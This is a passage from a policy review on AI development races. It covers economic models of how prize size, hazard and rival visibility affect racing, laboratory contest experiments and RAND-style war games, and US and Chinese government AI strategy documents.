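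Inspections must also reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible for a superintelligence project, which would need huge, visible data centers and wouldn't yet be part of the economy, but unlikely to work for AI in general, because civilian and military uses look alike and AI will be everywhere. So if states are mainly competing to adopt AI, as the diffusion view holds, they would find that race much harder to end by treaty than a race to build one dangerous system. Even frontier development may be hard to separate from the wider economy, since today's most capable models are commercial products.

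### What the models take for granted

In most of these models, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. In the real competition, the losers keep building, so their accidents count too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In other models, such as those in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the race doesn't end with one win, and companies go on earning profits and share a continuing risk of disaster. These models can predict different effects from a smaller prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another extension, finds that risks which build up over time and fall on everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

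The players also know how large the prize is, whereas governments have to guess, and their guesses range from a few months of slightly better software to permanent domination. A government that thinks there is a 90 percent chance that e is 0.1 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 has an average e of 0.19. If five teams held this belief and knew nothing about each other's capability, they would barely reach complete safety. If they instead put the chance of e = 1 at 30 percent, the average would be 0.37 and the risk of disaster 46 percent. So governments don't have to be certain of the diffusion view for it to reduce race pressure, but believing there is a 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage can undo much of its effect.

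The models treat each racer as a single rational actor. But a state includes a president who faces an election, armed forces that want budgets and companies with shareholders, and Roussel and colleagues note that these domestic contests can lead to choices that harm the country in the long run. A company's e may be close to 1 while its country's is near zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges another standard simplification, that the race has two identical players, whereas the real one may include private companies and smaller states. People may also race when it is not the rational choice, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human players into a race much like Han and colleagues'.

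## Game theory over time: why a smaller prize may not slow a race

Teams in most race models choose their precautions once, but real AI companies decide month after month how much of their computing power to spend on building a stronger model, and all of them are exposed to the danger in the meantime. Economists have begun to model this longer race, and they find that a smaller prize usually slows the racers, but sometimes only a little, and in one case it makes slowing down harder.

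### What makes a company accept a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies in a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power goes into making its models more capable. A larger share shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research.

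Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the chance that a catastrophe happens this month if none has happened yet. Hazards add up, so 1 percent a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Delay is worth the amount it takes off this total. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month would cut the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + k(N − 1)p

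- N is the number of companies (3).
- r is the discount rate, meaning how much less a company values money that arrives a month later (0.25 percent).
- k measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets it at 0.075, which means that a company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.
- p is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half). At that share, the prize is worth three times what each company keeps even if it loses.

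Suppose the three companies are level and one of them slows down by a month. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Waiting a month for its money reduces the payoff by another 0.25 percent. The delay also makes the world safer, but if all three race at the same speed, each causes only a third of the hazard, so one company's delay provides only a third of the safety benefit of a delay by all three. To make up for the 2.75 percent loss, a month's delay by everyone would have to be worth three times as much, or 8.25 percent.

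Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent a month of this total. The hazard externality, the danger that each company's speed creates for the other two, adds 0.50, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. If a common rule set the same research share for all three companies, no company's odds of winning would change, and the industry would count all of the hazard it avoided. It would then accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 percent.

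### How far a smaller prize slows the race

These are the results for different values of the contest.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

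Only the product of k and p enters the formula, so halving the prize's share has the same effect as halving the value of a head start. Either one lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. But halving the share would require the prize to fall by two thirds, from three times what a loser keeps to just as much as a loser keeps. If the prize fell only by half, the hurdle would still be 5.75 percent, 23 times the hurdle under a common rule.

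Adding competitors can offset the effect of a smaller prize. When the prize is three times what a loser keeps, the hurdle is 5.0 percent for two companies, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. By the same formula, four companies would race as hard for a prize worth 1.9 times what a loser keeps as three would for the original prize. Cheap ways of copying the frontier could both shrink the prize and let in a new competitor.

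Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, more of the industry's fixed total goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though the AI they are trying to build has a negative expected value for them. These firms would race even without overestimating the prize, so correcting their beliefs about it might not stop them.

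### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much of the race comes from the contest. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes racing companies put half their computing power into research and picks the value of k that would make them do so. The 7.5 percent is what remains of the total hurdle after subtracting the other two parts. Companies that thought the danger was smaller would race at the same speed for a much smaller prize. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, the total hurdle needed to explain the same speed drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and the contest's part drops from 7.5 to about 1.

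How much the contest matters also depends on whether one removes it before or after making companies count all of the hazard they cause. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each company first had to count all of the hazard it caused, racing would carry a 33 percent risk, and removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The two forces multiply, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger has three times as much reason to chase the prize. A rule that made companies liable for the damage they cause could therefore reduce the risk even if the prize stayed large.

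The effect of the prize disappears if the danger is small enough. Below a catastrophe probability of about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make companies put more than half their computing power into research, even with no prize. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology, with an ordinary prize and ordinary accidents, should therefore not expect the smaller prize to slow companies down in this model, but should also be less worried if companies don't slow down.

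Gan lists other limits. Each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, its safety effort is fixed, and its computing power grows at the same rate whatever it does. Income from customers during the period doesn't count. This last omission matters for the diffusion view, which expects most of AI's value to come from serving users. A company that earned a lot from customers would have a reason to move computing power from research to serving them, so the race might be slower than in Gan's results.

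### What one company can do alone

Suppose one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule. Its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule at the same level would lower it to 6 percent, so one company's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would. That is slightly less than the third one might expect from one company in three, but the company that restrains itself gives up most of its chance of the prize.

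In a race among three companies, how the other two react when one slows down depends on the size of the prize. Each of them becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes it more careful. But it is also in a closer contest with the remaining rival, which makes speed more valuable. The two effects balance when the prize is worth exactly three times what a loser keeps, as in Gan's main case. If the prize is smaller, a company that slows down a little makes its rivals go slightly faster. A smaller prize therefore slows everyone down but makes the others less likely to follow one company's example.

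Safety rules that don't limit speed have a similar problem. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would raise their research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so in Gan's model it can lower the danger without changing any company's reason to race.

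Full publication would slow companies as much as a common rule would. If every company published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger that its own research added. Real AI companies publish only part of what they learn, and late, so the effect would be weaker. This model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings.

### When companies would pace themselves

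In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two companies would slow down without any rule. Each company can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (top speed) and change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. If either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a hazard λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Otherwise, there is no danger.

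A year of a company's own progress at top speed raises its profits at a rate α, and a year of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose the two are level with each other and with safety, and that the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety they get. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no hazard. With a discount rate r, the two paths are worth

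- racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)
- pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, companies cannot keep pacing together permanently, because either would do better by racing. Between that level and (1 − g)α, Fudenberg and Koh find that either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

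Slowing down alone reduces a company's profit growth by α(1 − g). If its rival slows down too, the company regains β(1 − g), because the rival's slower progress harms it less. This gain is the difference between the thresholds. When a rival's progress does little harm, the company therefore regains little, and the hazard must be higher before a joint slowdown is worthwhile.

Suppose safety advances at half of top speed (g = 0.5) and the hazard of being ahead of it is 6 percent a year.

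| Gain from own progress (α) | Harm from rival's progress (β) | Pacing possible above | Racing impossible above | Result at a 6% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 10% | Either |
| 20% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | Racing only |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | Pacing only |

The only change from the first row to the second is that a rival's lead does less harm, and as a result pacing is no longer possible. Both companies now prefer racing to pacing, even if they could sign a binding agreement, because they gain more from progress than they lose from the danger. People outside the two companies may disagree, since the companies count only their own profits.

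In the third row, each company also gains less from its own progress, and the hazard is high enough to make both pace. A smaller prize can mean either the second row or the third, depending on why it is smaller. If users don't need the best model, as Furman's comparison with ever faster cars suggests, the leader gains less from progress at the frontier, and the third row applies. The second row applies to a government that expects great wealth from its own AI and no harm from its rival's. Such a government isn't afraid of losing, but it has no reason to slow down.

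Safety research helps in every row, because both thresholds fall as g rises. If safety advanced at 80 percent of top speed instead of 50 percent, racing would be impossible above a hazard of 4 percent in the first two rows and 2 percent in the third. At a hazard of 6 percent, the companies would pace in all three cases.

Pacing also requires that the companies not start too far ahead of safety. Otherwise they would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and they keep racing. The leader also has to wait for its rival to draw level, which may be hard to explain to investors.

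### What rivals can see

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh study a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the model. A company can then break an agreement to pace and build a lead before anyone notices. If the hazard is between the two thresholds, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

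The less harm a rival's lead does, the shorter the delay must be for companies to keep pacing. With a 16 percent discount rate and the other figures from the first row of the table, they can keep pacing if the delay is no longer than about 4.2 years. If the harm is 10 percent instead of 15, the limit is about 1.9 years. If progress, hazard and discounting all ran six times as fast, the limits would be about eight and four months, which is close to how long companies might hold back a model. An outside evaluator who works inside a company and reports what it is developing would shorten the delay.

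More information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues model countries that race to develop a powerful and risky military technology. Openness often reduces the danger, because a country that overestimates its rival may neglect safety for speed, and one that learns it is far behind may give up. But two countries that learn they are nearly level may drop most of their precautions to win. When a small lead decides the race, this effect can make public information more dangerous than secrecy. A smaller prize doesn't remove this risk, because the size of the prize doesn't determine how much a small lead improves the odds of winning.

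### From companies to countries

A country that slows its own companies has to consider whether foreign ones will catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so its progress slows. The more the follower relied on learning from the leader, the longer the leader can pause before the follower catches up. If 58 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader, catching up takes 1.5 times the original lead, and if 80 percent did, it takes twice the original lead. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario rather than from data, so the reasoning is better evidence than the number.

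A foreign rival still limits how long a country can pause. Without foreign competition, a common rule for domestic companies would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent, but if a foreign rival is racing, the same rule would let it overtake after about 14 months. If both countries race, Gan's model gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk to 29 percent, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27 percent. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A joint pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3 percent.

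These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes. If the follower also finishes, with its own weaker safety research, the risk is 99 percent if both race and 94 percent if only the leader pauses. In that case the leader's restraint lowers the risk only slightly, and the follower's safety matters most.

A pause also becomes harder to enforce as it goes on, because both countries keep building data centers. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than 6. The less time a country has to respond, the more inspections it takes to discourage cheating. In Gan's example of a planned 36-month pause, the inspections become too expensive for an agreement after about 19 months. If they cost half as much, the agreement can hold until about month 32, when too little of the pause is left for the follower to catch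 up in secret. If they cost twice as much, no agreement is possible.

That example includes a national prize, the value of controlling what happens after the race. Gan sets this at 4 and the value of surviving at 1, and says that neither number is based on evidence. If both countries make the same choice, each gets half of the control, and if only one advances, it gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same formulas with smaller prizes give a country the following payoffs.

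| Value of control | Rival pauses: pause / advance | Rival advances: pause / advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 / 3.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 | Race, or an agreement lasting about 19 months |
| 3 | 2.05 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.7 | Race, or an agreement lasting about 30 months |
| 2.4 | 1.78 / 1.92 | 0.6 / 0.52 | One advances and the other waits |
| 1 | 1.15 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.1 | Both pause without an agreement |

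As the prize shrinks, an agreement at first becomes easier to keep, because cheating gains less. When the prize falls to 2.4, the agreement fails, because a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it from cheating. At 1, neither country has any reason to advance. So even for countries, the benefit of a smaller prize doesn't grow steadily. A government that partly accepted the diffusion view could be a less effective partner in an agreement than one that rejected it.

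Two related models find that countries take fewer risks when less is at stake between them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before it catches up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. Highly hostile rivals may not show this restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) studies a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead brings large rewards, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes. The bargain resembles what the diffusion view recommends, since the follower gets technology to adopt without inventing it.

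### The prize that stays

Gan's papers involve two separate prizes, the value to a country of controlling what happens after the race and the market that a company hopes to win. The diffusion view concerns the national prize, so an American company's hurdle for accepting a month's delay stays at 8.3 percent, however small that prize becomes.

Companies could also keep racing each other within one country. Even if the American government believed that coming second to China hardly mattered, OpenAI would still want to beat Anthropic and Google. The diffusion view would slow these companies only indirectly, by making their government more willing to slow them. The usual argument against a rule that slows them all is that a foreign rival would overtake them, and a government that doesn't mind being overtaken can ignore that argument.

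That government would still have to act, because a company gains by breaking a voluntary promise to go slowly as long as the others keep theirs. Companies that agree among themselves on how fast to develop their products might also violate competition law. The government could impose a binding rule with less harm to the country than most politicians now assume, but the companies with the most to lose from it would have a strong reason to tell officials that the national prize is large.

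## Laboratory experiments and simulation games on racing

The race models assume that competitors calculate correctly. To study how people really behave, economists pay volunteers to play simplified races, and research organizations have officials and experts act out an AI crisis. The economists can control what players compete for, but the stakes are small and the players are ordinary volunteers. The crisis exercises involve people who might make the real decisions, but have no control group.

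### A race for two pounds

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the closest laboratory version of the theoretical race games. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Each pair of players ran rival companies competing for "technological supremacy".

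In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know how long it would last (nine rounds on average). The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

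Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only players who won or tied faced this risk. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

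Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices, from round 2 onward |
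|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results surprised them. Its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than players in the other groups, but 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Nationality didn't predict choices in the study's regressions, so the difference may be real, but this comparison is weaker evidence than one planned from the start.

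The rules help explain why a higher risk deterred so few people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe choice then turns a tie into a win. It adds a 10 percent risk of a setback in the 90 percent group (90 ÷ 9) and about 7 percent in the 60 percent group. The prize is large enough that this choice raises expected earnings in every group, from 59 points to 99 even at the higher risk.

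### Copying a rival and falling behind

The study's other findings came from analyses the researchers chose after seeing the data. The strongest is that players copied their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival did. If companies behave this way, one company's restraint might spread further than it does in Gan's model, where rivals respond only to their own chances of winning.

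Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they haven't shown that one player's choice causes the other's. Some pairs may simply contain two bold players. In their preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the effect of the rival's last choice was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. But that analysis could hide real copying, because copying makes the two players in a pair alike.

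The finding in the study's title is more fragile. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind tended to choose it less often. The rules also give players who are sure to lose a reason to choose Unsafe. They earn more each round by doing so and face no risk, because only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback.

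The study provides little evidence on whether a smaller prize would make racers more careful, because it varied the danger but kept the competition the same, with a prize of 100 points in every group. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game had no hazard externality. Adding one could make people more reckless, because they would bear less of the harm, or more careful, because they would not want to harm others.

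### Contests and their prizes

Other experiments vary the competition. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway play a contest in which taking risks could only hurt them. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 100 points and could bet any number of them on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying out four times the bet. The player with the most points won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

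Most students bet, even though the best choice is to bet nothing, whatever the others do. Someone who bets has only a 20 percent chance of winning the lottery. If three rivals all bet, there is a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that they all lose, and the player who kept all 100 points then wins.

| Contest | Average bet | Bet nothing | Bet everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
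| Four players | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Four players, told the winner's total after each round | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |

Students took more risk when there were more rivals, and more still when they could see how well the winner had done. The others bet more in the next round when the last winner's total was higher. Some students learned to bet nothing, but those who never tried it raised their bets as the game went on. In a version where the lottery paid ten times the bet, the average bet hardly changed. This suggests that the students thought a contest called for boldness, not that they had mistaken the goal for collecting points.

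This result raises doubts about the last step of the diffusion argument, which assumes that people race less when they have less to gain. These students took risks that lowered their chance of winning. If company heads and ministers do the same, showing them that they have little to gain from winning may not be enough to stop them from racing.

Eriksen and Kvaløy paid the winner 50 kroner in contests with two players and 100 in contests with four, to keep average earnings equal. Students took less risk in the two-player contests, but the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer players from the effect of the smaller prize.

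An experiment in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) found that competitors take more risk the more often someone evaluates their results. AI companies see new rankings whenever one of them releases a model, so frequent public comparison may add to race pressure even if the prize stays the same.

In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström varied the prizes directly. Players could pay to raise their average performance, which is like doing better work, or to raise its spread, which is like gambling on a very good result at the risk of a very bad one. When the winner took everything, players spent heavily on spread. When everyone was paid except one loser, who was punished, players spent less on spread and had a high average, and they liked this arrangement best. This is the best laboratory support for the claim that a smaller prize for coming first reduces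 risk-taking. The effect was imprecise, because players often stuck with their earlier choices when the prizes changed.

An adoption race could resemble the contest with one loser if most countries do well from AI and only a country that neglects it falls far behind. Fear of coming last might then lead countries to adopt AI steadily rather than recklessly, but only if steady adoption is enough to avoid last place, which depends on how fast other countries adopt it.

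These results transfer to AI only in part. Students playing for a few kroner have little reason to think hard, while a company can hire people to work out the best strategy. Companies and governments also have boards, lawyers and regulators who can stop a bad gamble. But their leaders may care about winning far more than a student does. In these contests, a failed gamble also harmed only the gambler, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone. The experiments are therefore better evidence that prizes and rivals affect risk-taking than of how large the effect would be in a real race.

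### War games with officials and experts

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the future of AI, teams play the United States, China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American and Chinese teams were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

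The game's facilitators reviewed 43 sessions held over four years and found that races tended to destabilize the simulated world. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which then came under strain. Theft and sabotage of AI systems mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These patterns can help planners find problems they might otherwise overlook. They are weaker evidence about how the real world works, because the game's designers and moderators decide what follows from each move. When the moderator said that the chip ban had raised the odds of an invasion, he was applying a judgment built into the game. The players in Paris were also competing for AGI from the start, so the design rested on the assumption that AGI was worth racing for, which proponents of the diffusion view dispute.

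In the "Day After AGI" series, run by the research organization RAND, participants play members of a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security, and recommend a response to a crisis. According to Rich Girven, one of the researchers involved, the team held 52 two-hour exercises on nine scenarios within about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per exercise.

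One of these scenarios deals directly with a race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of it. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

Players disagreed about what the first country to build AGI would gain, and their recommendations followed from that. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. A player's view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about the risks of AI to humanity leaned toward an understanding with China, even if the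 United States lost some of its lead.

This is the most relevant evidence so far that belief in a large prize makes officials accept more danger. It supports the diffusion view's claim that persuading governments the prize is smaller would reduce race pressure. But the players held their beliefs before the game began. Someone who distrusts China may both expect a first-mover advantage and favor aggressive measures, in which case changing the expectation wouldn't change the preference. Predd and colleagues also report what players argued but not how many took each position, so the strength of the link is unknown.

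Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. In a real crisis, officials might look for evidence of how large that advantage would be before deciding how hard to race. They would have to do this in days, and in the scenario both the Chinese deadline and the American company's claim pressed players to hurry.

### An experiment that would test the diffusion view

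The game in which pairs of companies race could test the diffusion view with two changes. In the original, the loser gets none of the 100 points. A new version could keep the total at 100 but give the loser a share, as a country would have if it could adopt its rival's technology. The setback should also threaten every player, so that a player who is sure to lose still has a reason to avoid risks.

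If the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent, each player can expect to earn the following number of points.

| Winner's and loser's shares | Rival always Safe: stay Safe / choose Unsafe once | Rival always Unsafe: stay Safe / always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 59 / 99 | 5 / 7 |
| 75 and 25 | 59 / 77 | 30 / 7 |
| 55 and 45 | 59 / 59 | 50 / 7 |

The table shows two reasons for racing. The defensive reason is to take risks because the rival does. It disappears once the loser keeps a quarter of the points, because losing safely is then much better than taking risks too. The opportunistic reason is to take a small risk to beat a careful rival, and it disappears only when the shares are almost equal. If people calculated this way, a moderately smaller prize would stop them from racing out of fear but not from taking small risks to beat a careful rival.

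Each pair would receive a randomly assigned split. If the diffusion argument is right about behavior, Unsafe choices should become less common as the loser's share grows. If they stay near the original experiment's 56 percent even with a 55–45 split, people are racing for the sake of winning, as the Norwegian students seemed to be. A further version could add the hazard externality by making one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. *Winner Takes It All*, an experiment at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, similarly compares contests with one winner to contests with several, but it measures players' willingness to take risks in a separate task where they inflate a virtual balloon that may burst.

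None of this would show how officials behave. RAND could study that by adding a control group to its exercises. In half of the sessions, participants would read an intelligence assessment that rivals will match any AI system within six months and that lasting gains depend on wide adoption. In the other half, they would read that the first country to build AGI will keep its advantage. Everything else in the scenario would be the same, and each group would vote on a fixed list of responses at the end.

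Researchers could recruit enough officials for a small trial. The RAND report *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and experts, though on a different crisis, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Players in one session influence each other, so each session counts as a single observation. With 52 sessions, 26 of each kind, the trial would very probably detect a large effect, such as a fall from 70 to 30 percent in the share of sessions that recommend racing. If the fall were only from 60 to 40 percent, the chance of detecting it would be about 30 percent. At its present pace, RAND would need several years of exercises to detect the smaller effect reliably, unless it also recorded each player's vote before the group began to talk.

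## Government documents: which race states say they are running

In RAND's exercises, officials who expected the first country with AGI to keep an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Governments also publish what they expect to gain from AI, in strategies, budgets and orders. These texts are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, since a ministry may say it is in a race because it wants funding or hopes to impress a rival. But officials have to carry them out, so a government that had accepted the diffusion view would probably show it in these documents.

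### The American plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" that America must win, as it won the space race. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, expect whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. They want American allies to build on American chips, models and applications. Unlike the first Moon landing, this kind of victory would include the spread of older technology, such as a Brazilian bank's use of a year-old American model.

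The White House comes close to Ding's position on AI use at home. It says the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organizations, and not necessarily the supply of models. It blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Its proposed remedies include test sites where companies can try AI and share the results, and measurements of how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. It also wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, rival and enemy security services have adopted AI, which could turn adoption itself into a race.

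The White House mostly treats safety rules as an obstacle. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, which included basic safety reporting requirements, and his AI Action Plan would steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But according to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House also gave priority to research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), testing, national security assessments and biosecurity. The plan's main ideas are only proposals, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, though Trump signed three executive orders that put some of them into effect. American policy therefore still supports safety through research and testing, but not by limiting what companies may build.

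### The Pentagon's memo

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Hegseth signed on January 9. In it, he called adoption rates one of the "decisive variables" of the AI era, then ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies, so the race he describes is mainly to put them to use fastest.

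Much of the memo reads like the diffusion view applied to an army. Hegseth wants AI in the hands of three million soldiers and civilians. He also wants the department to redesign its work as if today's AI had existed from the start, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. But he still thinks having the newest models matters. He wants them in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. In Epoch AI's data, the median leading model held first place for about seven weeks. If the Pentagon took the full 30 days, it would typically use the best model for less than three weeks before a better one came out.

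Several of his orders weaken the checks that slow deployment down:

- He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.
- He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which rules out the stricter limits that some AI companies put on their models.
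- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

He also asks for monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy AI, but the published memo doesn't require reports on failures. An officer who spends two extra months testing a system will look slow in these reports, which won't show any accident her testing prevented. The memo is the clearest case of a government that believes adoption decides the contest and therefore sees reason for less caution.

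### China's "AI Plus"

A month after the American plan, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" program, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The program sets targets for use. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The program doesn't mention AGI or describe a race with any country.

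The State Council doesn't define the rate, so it's unclear how hard the target is to reach. According to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. If the target meant that 70 percent of China's 1.4 billion people should own one, the country would need 980 million devices, or about five years of shipments at that pace. If it meant 70 percent of new phones, companies could reach it by adding an AI assistant to the models they already sell. Under either definition, the target measures how widely AI is used, not how intensively. The program also calls for AI courses at every level of education, a kind of skill infrastructure that Ding recommends.

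China's plans for manufacturing are more specific. According to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, the government wants manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, with specialized models for every industry, and plans to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

The State Council warns of models whose workings nobody can inspect, false answers and biased algorithms, all of which are dangers of systems already in use. It asks for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and wants government offices to adopt AI in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". It also wants rules that tolerate trial and error. Its tone is more cautious than Hegseth's, but this is a civilian program, and an equivalent order from the Chinese army would be a fairer comparison.

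### India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Countries far from the frontier have the most reason to accept the diffusion view, since they are unlikely to win a race to invent. Yet their governments also fund their own models and computing power.

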